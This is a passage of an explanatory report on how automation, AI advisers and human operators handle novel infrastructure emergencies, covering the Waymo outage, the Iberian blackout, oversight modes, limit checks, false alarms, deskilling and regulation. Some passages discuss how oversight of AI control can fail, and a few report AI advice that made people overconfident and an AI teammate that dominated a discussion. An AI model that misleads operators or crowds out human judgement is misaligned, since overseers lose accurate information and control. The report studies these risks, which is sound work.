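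Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

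A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 110 (both figures are invented). After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes three minutes to reach a person. Each waiting car may also block the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing the jam could mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system and its remote staff handle each car separately.

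The individual problem was familiar, and the cars had a correct rule for it. But the scale was new, and thousands of reasonable requests for human help together made the whole service fail. Handing uncertain cases to a person works when they arrive one at a time, but in a widespread emergency many systems need help at once. The outage also hit mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars could have lost contact with the people who were supposed to help.

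Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are difficult to separate, because the company chose how many people would answer the requests that the software triggered. People eventually dealt with the problem by simple means. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and Waymo told its cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. The company later began updating the cars to account for a region-wide power cut.

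Waymo's impressive figure of 7,000 crossings is the company's own count of successes. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of crossings where a car got stuck, and a fair comparison with human drivers would require the number who got stuck or crashed at the same signals. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Success at ordinary dark signals is weak evidence of that, because an earthquake would also bring blocked roads and people trying to escape.

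### What was new, and who could act on it

| Case | What was new | Time to act | What mainly determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian grid | A chain of known weaknesses | About 10 minutes, then seconds | Automatic equipment |
| Three Mile Island | The stuck valve, but only to the operators | Hours | A misreading of the instruments |
| Fukushima Daini | The height of the tsunami | About three days | Improvisation and a surviving power line |
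| *Dali* | The location of a familiar kind of fault | About four minutes | The ship's distance from the bridge |
| San Francisco | The number of dark signals at once | Minutes to hours | The capacity of remote staff |

Fukushima Daini and San Francisco are the clearest gray swans. People knew that tsunamis flood coasts and that power cuts darken traffic signals, but the size of each event made it difficult to handle. The Iberian blackout is the closest to a black swan, although textbooks already described most of its mechanism. Somebody knew an important part of the cause beforehand in every case except perhaps the *Dali*, where even the electrician who fitted the wire may not have noticed the mistake.

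This weakens the common assumption that novel emergencies are hard because the necessary knowledge doesn't exist. If it does exist, the task is to get it to the right person in time, and a language model trained on a wide range of text could help with that. The model would still need access to the decisive facts, which in these failures were a manufacturer's memos, the protective settings of individual power plants and the position of one label. None of these would normally appear in public text.

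No one is known to have resolved any of these five emergencies by applying an idea from a distant field. The responders who did well knew their own system thoroughly, like the nuclear crews in the simulator studies. The later investigations of the Iberian blackout and the Key Bridge collapse drew on several fields, but even there each specialist contributed only a part.

In the last seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed at 12:33, only automatic protection could have responded, and any advice to operators would have come too late. Automation may also have been the only possible response in the first moments after the *Dali* lost power, when a backup that started by itself could have given the crew more time. But faster automation would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, where the plant started its emergency cooling automatically and the operators then cut it back. They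 had enough time to act but did not understand the plant's condition, which an AI adviser could in principle have explained to them.

### The limits of case reports

Investigators mostly study disasters, because governments don't set up expert panels when nothing happens. An operator who notices an odd reading and prevents a blackout may leave no report. Davis-Besse is a partial exception, but its crew's experience became famous only because an accident followed elsewhere. Fukushima Daini is well known as a dramatic success near a disaster. Five prominent cases cannot show how often experts succeed in novel emergencies, or how often they solve one with distant knowledge.

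Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Ara's *We have a problem with the tension* (2026) and Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) published recordings of calls to Red Eléctrica's control room, in which staff worried about voltage on 31 January and 7 April 2025. The calls show that the grid was unstable. But in the calls that Ara quotes, staff complained that the voltage had fallen too low, while on 28 April, the day of the blackout, it rose too high. To judge whether the calls should have alarmed anyone, we would also need to know how many similar calls came before days when nothing happened.

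Investigators often depend on evidence from people who could be harmed by the findings. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the investigating panel struggled to get good data from Spanish companies. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* reports that Spanish utilities objected to having the grid operator's representatives on the panel. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, argued that the representatives' expertise was necessary and that the panel drew its members from across Europe to keep any single operator from having undue influence.

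Investigators can't rerun a failure with one thing changed. Simulations are the nearest substitute, but they are easy to overinterpret. Red Eléctrica simulated the blackout with conventional power plants controlling voltage as the rules required, and found no collapse. It says panel members from outside the company obtained a similar result. This is good evidence that those plants mattered, but not that they were the only cause. Automatic reactors, wider margins, or wind and solar plants that responded to voltage might also have prevented the blackout. When a failure depends on several conditions, all of them necessary, a simulation can make any one of them look like the cause, depending on which one the company or agency running it chooses to change.

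No report can show what a capable AI agent would have advised in Spain at 12:22 or in Pennsylvania in 1979, or whether the staff would have followed the advice, and this missing comparison matters most for the question of AI. Researchers could partly fill the gap by replaying the Spanish grid's data up to 12:22 to AI agents and to engineers, mixed with data from many uneventful mornings, so that neither group knew which morning ended in a blackout. They would have to disguise the case well, because current models and most power engineers have probably read about it.

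## How AI and human experts work together under surprise

A common proposal is for AI to do the routine work and hand anything new to a human expert. This works only if something recognises that the situation is new, there is time for a handover, and enough people are free to take over and still have the skill to do so. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, there are theoretical limits on how well any detector can recognise novelty, and in San Francisco Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than people could answer them.

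*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on automated industrial plants and aircraft, identified a weakness in this arrangement. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave people with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators then get the hardest problems but little of the easier work that would prepare them.

### One grid failure under four kinds of oversight

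Sharma and Pursiainen propose a more detailed division of labour, with four modes of human oversight. The table applies these modes to the hypothetical failure in which thousands of inverters disturb one another and disconnect in waves.

| Oversight mode | Who decides | What happens in the inverter failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | The automatic system, within preset limits | Within milliseconds, batteries inject power and protective devices isolate the worst-affected lines |
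| Human on the loop | The system, while a person watches and can override it | Over the next minutes, AI adjusts voltages in the part of the grid that still works, and an operator can stop it |
| Human in the loop | A person, who must approve each major action | Over the next hours, AI proposes an order for reconnecting districts, and an operator approves or rejects each step |
| Human in command | People, who set the goals and limits | Managers decide that hospitals come first and that no updated inverter may reconnect until engineers have tested it |

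Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to switch between modes or use several at once. Their scheme takes account of a task's speed and the harm an error could do, as well as how unexpected the situation is. The inverter failure shows why the simpler proposal is incomplete. The failure is new from its first millisecond, but nobody can hand it to a person that quickly, so automatic equipment has to deal with the most novel moments of the emergency. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A country can't easily give up its grid, but it can run it with wider safety margins.

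Human-on-the-loop oversight may be less protective than it sounds, because an operator can override a system only after noticing that it is wrong. Bainbridge points out that if a computer decides faster than people and considers more factors, nobody can check its decisions in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the inverter failure, the AI might cancel each small voltage disturbance, so the operators' screens look normal until the AI runs out of reserve. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously and to watch for unusual movements in what they control. A grid display could also show how much of its reserve the AI is using, since the voltage can look steady even when 95% of the reserve is gone.

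Having a person approve each step creates a different problem, because people need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who has to approve an AI's plan 20 seconds after being called in doesn't have that understanding, so the approval may add little protection.

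### Checking what the AI proposes

A simpler device can sometimes limit an AI system faster than a person could. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an ISO/IEC technical report that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment controlled by AI. Suppose an AI system issues a command to raise the voltage at one point of the grid to 1.08 times its design value. An independent controller with a fixed limit of 1.05 times the design value would block the command.

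A physics simulation can also check the expected consequences of a proposal, such as reconnecting 200 megawatts of solar power. The proposal goes ahead only if the simulated voltages and flows stay within their limits.

If the simulator doesn't include the new cause, however, it might show that a reconnection is safe when it would start the next wave of failures, or that a good proposal would do harm. For example, an AI agent that has read the inverters' manual might propose disconnecting a third of them because they may be disturbing one another, but the simulator would show only the loss of useful generation. Agreement between two systems is also weak confirmation if both lack the same piece of knowledge.

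A fixed limit on a measured quantity depends less on the cause of the failure, since a voltage of 1.08 per unit is too high for the equipment whatever produced it. But fixed rules also contain assumptions. In the Iberian blackout, automatic devices designed for a shortage of generation made the excess voltage worse.

Operators can reduce these risks by testing the simulator against measurements from the live grid. If it can't reproduce the last ten minutes, they have a reason to distrust its forecast for the next ten. They can also act in small steps that are easy to reverse. For example, they might reconnect 10 megawatts instead of 200 and stop if the voltage rises by ten times the predicted amount. Small steps take longer, so they suit restoration better than the first minutes of a collapse.

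CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns from AI to ordinary automation or manual control, and to plan how they would bypass a failed AI system. A threshold helps only if poor AI performance is measurable and staff can run the plant without the AI.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose that 1 operating hour in 10,000 is truly novel, or about one hour every 14 months. A novelty alarm catches 95% of those hours but also sounds in 1% of ordinary ones. Over 10,000 hours, it would produce an average of 0.95 genuine alarms and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

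0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094, or about 1%.

The alarm would sound roughly every four days, and staff would investigate about 105 false alarms for each genuine one. Catching every novel hour would raise the share of genuine alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the detector could sound in only about 1 in 10,500 ordinary hours.

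If two detectors made independent errors, an alarm that required both to agree would catch 90% of novel hours and raise the share of alarms that are genuine to 47%. But detectors that read the same sensors would probably both react to the same unusual but harmless morning, so the improvement could be much smaller.

The alarm is still informative, since a novel event is 94 times as likely when it sounds, but its usefulness depends on how staff respond. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, 101 alarms take about 17 hours out of 10,000, which a control room could probably spare. Disconnecting a city each time would be absurd. A sensible first response is therefore one that is quick and causes little disruption, such as checking a second sensor or postponing risky maintenance.

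The greater danger is that staff will stop taking the alarm seriously after dozens of false ones. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further errors. They advise operators to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of real events. The 95% in this example would also be very hard to verify, because a utility has few novel hours on which to test a detector.

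### What happens to unused skills

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

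Skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one can make a process swing back and forth around its target. A skilled operator who has spent years watching automation may have become an inexperienced one, and usually has to take over when something is already wrong. Bainbridge adds that operators develop knowledge of a process by applying that knowledge and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute.

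Medicine provides recent evidence from working professionals. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those still done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study did not assign procedures at random, so a change in the patients or a seasonal difference could explain some or all of the decline.

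A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
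| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group, so there was no clear evidence of lasting learning or skill loss. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, which is close to the Polish figure. Together, the two studies suggest that skill loss is a real possibility, but they don't establish it.

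Even brief use of AI may affect how people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of help, people who lost the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This matters for infrastructure because a blackout or a failed communications link could take away the AI halfway through an emergency. However, the volunteers had little to lose by giving up on a problem, and trained operators might persist much longer when a city has no power.

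Doctors perform colonoscopies routinely, but a grid operator may never have restored power after a complete blackout, so AI can't take that practice away. It could, however, take away the everyday adjustments through which operators learn how the grid responds. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than a fixed response to each fault. Bainbridge also warns that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

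### Whether the combination beats either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Both figures matter to a utility. The first is the better guide to whether its operators should have an AI assistant. The second suggests that adding a person may have made an AI system worse at the tasks in these experiments. That isn't a reason to let the AI act alone unless it does better than people at the whole job, including the parts the experiments didn't measure.

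The result of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone. In one study in the review, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds, people scored 81%, AI scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In a novel emergency, both the operators and the AI may lack a known record of accuracy, which makes that judgement much harder.

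Most of these experiments predate today's language models, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Giving people and AI separate parts of a task looked more promising, but only three experiments tested this, and the gain could have been due to chance.

*AutoAnalysis (2026)*, in which AI agents find new studies and update the averages, covers almost entirely different experiments. People again did better with AI than without it, but the combination again did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Dividing the work was associated with better results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes a reanalysis that found the negative verdict on such teams "overly pessimistic", because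 earlier work had underestimated how much people learn. Operators could learn from daily use when an AI forecast is reliable, but they would have far less chance to learn this for a fault that has never occurred.

Good collaboration involves questioning the AI as well as receiving its answers. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy (2026)*, the small model Llama-3.1-8B raised people's scores by 16 percentage points on average, and the stronger GPT-4o by 24. The models differed much more when they worked alone. The paper attributes successful collaboration to drawing out useful answers, checking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree.

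*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study in which access to AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. In a control room, admitting ignorance often prompts a proper search for the cause of a failure, so losing that admission could be worse than losing a few correct answers.

AI advice can also mislead people by repeating what they already know. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes MIT research which found that a team can do worse if the person doesn't realise this repetition is happening. At Three Mile Island, an AI adviser that read the same misleading valve light as the operators could have told them that the valve was closed. They might have taken this as a second piece of evidence, although it came from the same light.

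Few of these experiments tested unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias (2025)* summarises a 2021 study in which people and AI worked together on out-of-distribution examples of three difficult tasks. The teams did not beat the AI alone, which is evidence against assuming that adding a person automatically fixes an AI system's errors on unfamiliar cases. But people in these experiments mostly chose among set options, whereas an operator can phone a power station, send someone to inspect a valve or try a small change. The experiments therefore probably understate what a good crew could add.

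### An adviser with knowledge of distant fields

AI could also suggest ideas while people keep control. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most students who had memorised a useful story failed to apply it until somebody told them one of the stories might help. A language model could give that kind of hint. For the inverter failure, it might mention feedback in amplifiers, which engineers have standard ways to detect.

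The students' hint was true, but an AI adviser might offer ten precedents of which nine are irrelevant. It would be more useful if it included a test with each one. For example, disconnecting some of the inverters should weaken the oscillation if they are disturbing one another, but make little difference if a damaged transformer is responsible. The crew could then compare the explanations using evidence instead of choosing the one that sounds best.

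SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a trial that shows how an AI teammate can disrupt a group's discussion. Nixon, Choi and colleagues gave 33 small groups of students about eighteen minutes to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, the groups learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. In 16 groups, one of the three members was an AI model playing a fellow student. The AI talked the most and contributed the least new information, and the two people became less responsive to each other.

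The trial is weak evidence about what a strong model could contribute to a diagnosis, because it used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the surprise raised a moral question rather than a technical one. The model's effect on conversation is more worrying, because one of the nuclear crews in Roth and colleagues' study lost time because its supervisor never mentioned a broken tank. An AI adviser would probably do less harm if it spoke only when it had a new fact to report or a test to propose.

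None of these experiments measured whether an AI adviser helps a crew use knowledge from a distant field in an infrastructure emergency. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026), a preregistered field experiment on how AI affects teams' performance and how they combine expertise, is a possible model for such a study. A control-room version could give crews the same unfamiliar fault and randomly assign them an AI adviser, a human specialist on the telephone or no extra help. Some crews should get an adviser who suggests a plausible but wrong precedent, because the harm from bad advice matters as much as the benefit of good advice.

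### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act treats many AI systems in infrastructure as high-risk. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, this includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, the systems must also have built-in limits that they can't override, and the people overseeing them need suitable competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that systems be robust, that they be monitored once in use, and that incidents be reported. It doesn't ban fully automatic operation, which some equipment needs because it has to act within milliseconds.

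These duties do not yet apply. The original deadline for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, was 2 August 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing this deadline entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The deadline for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies must comply. These matter because, as Sharma and Pursiainen note, such laws set broad boundaries but rarely specify how to put them into practice.

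CISA and its partners give more specific guidance, but it is voluntary. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in the systems that run physical equipment, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. The guidance dates from December 2025, before the strongest models of late 2026, but a model that is better at hard problems may still invent readings.

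An advisory role could still fit the guidance. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to that network. The AI could then read measurements and suggest a diagnosis but not operate a switch. Staff should learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or what they can see and hear at the plant. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice. Before Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox's customers received no such warning about its relief valves.

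Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. The commission plans to judge those policies against accepted frameworks for managing AI. One of its concerns is "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may work well until conditions change. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and identify the kind of AI they use, such as classical machine learning or a generative model. The inventories could show whether many utilities depend on the same model and might therefore make the same mistake at once.
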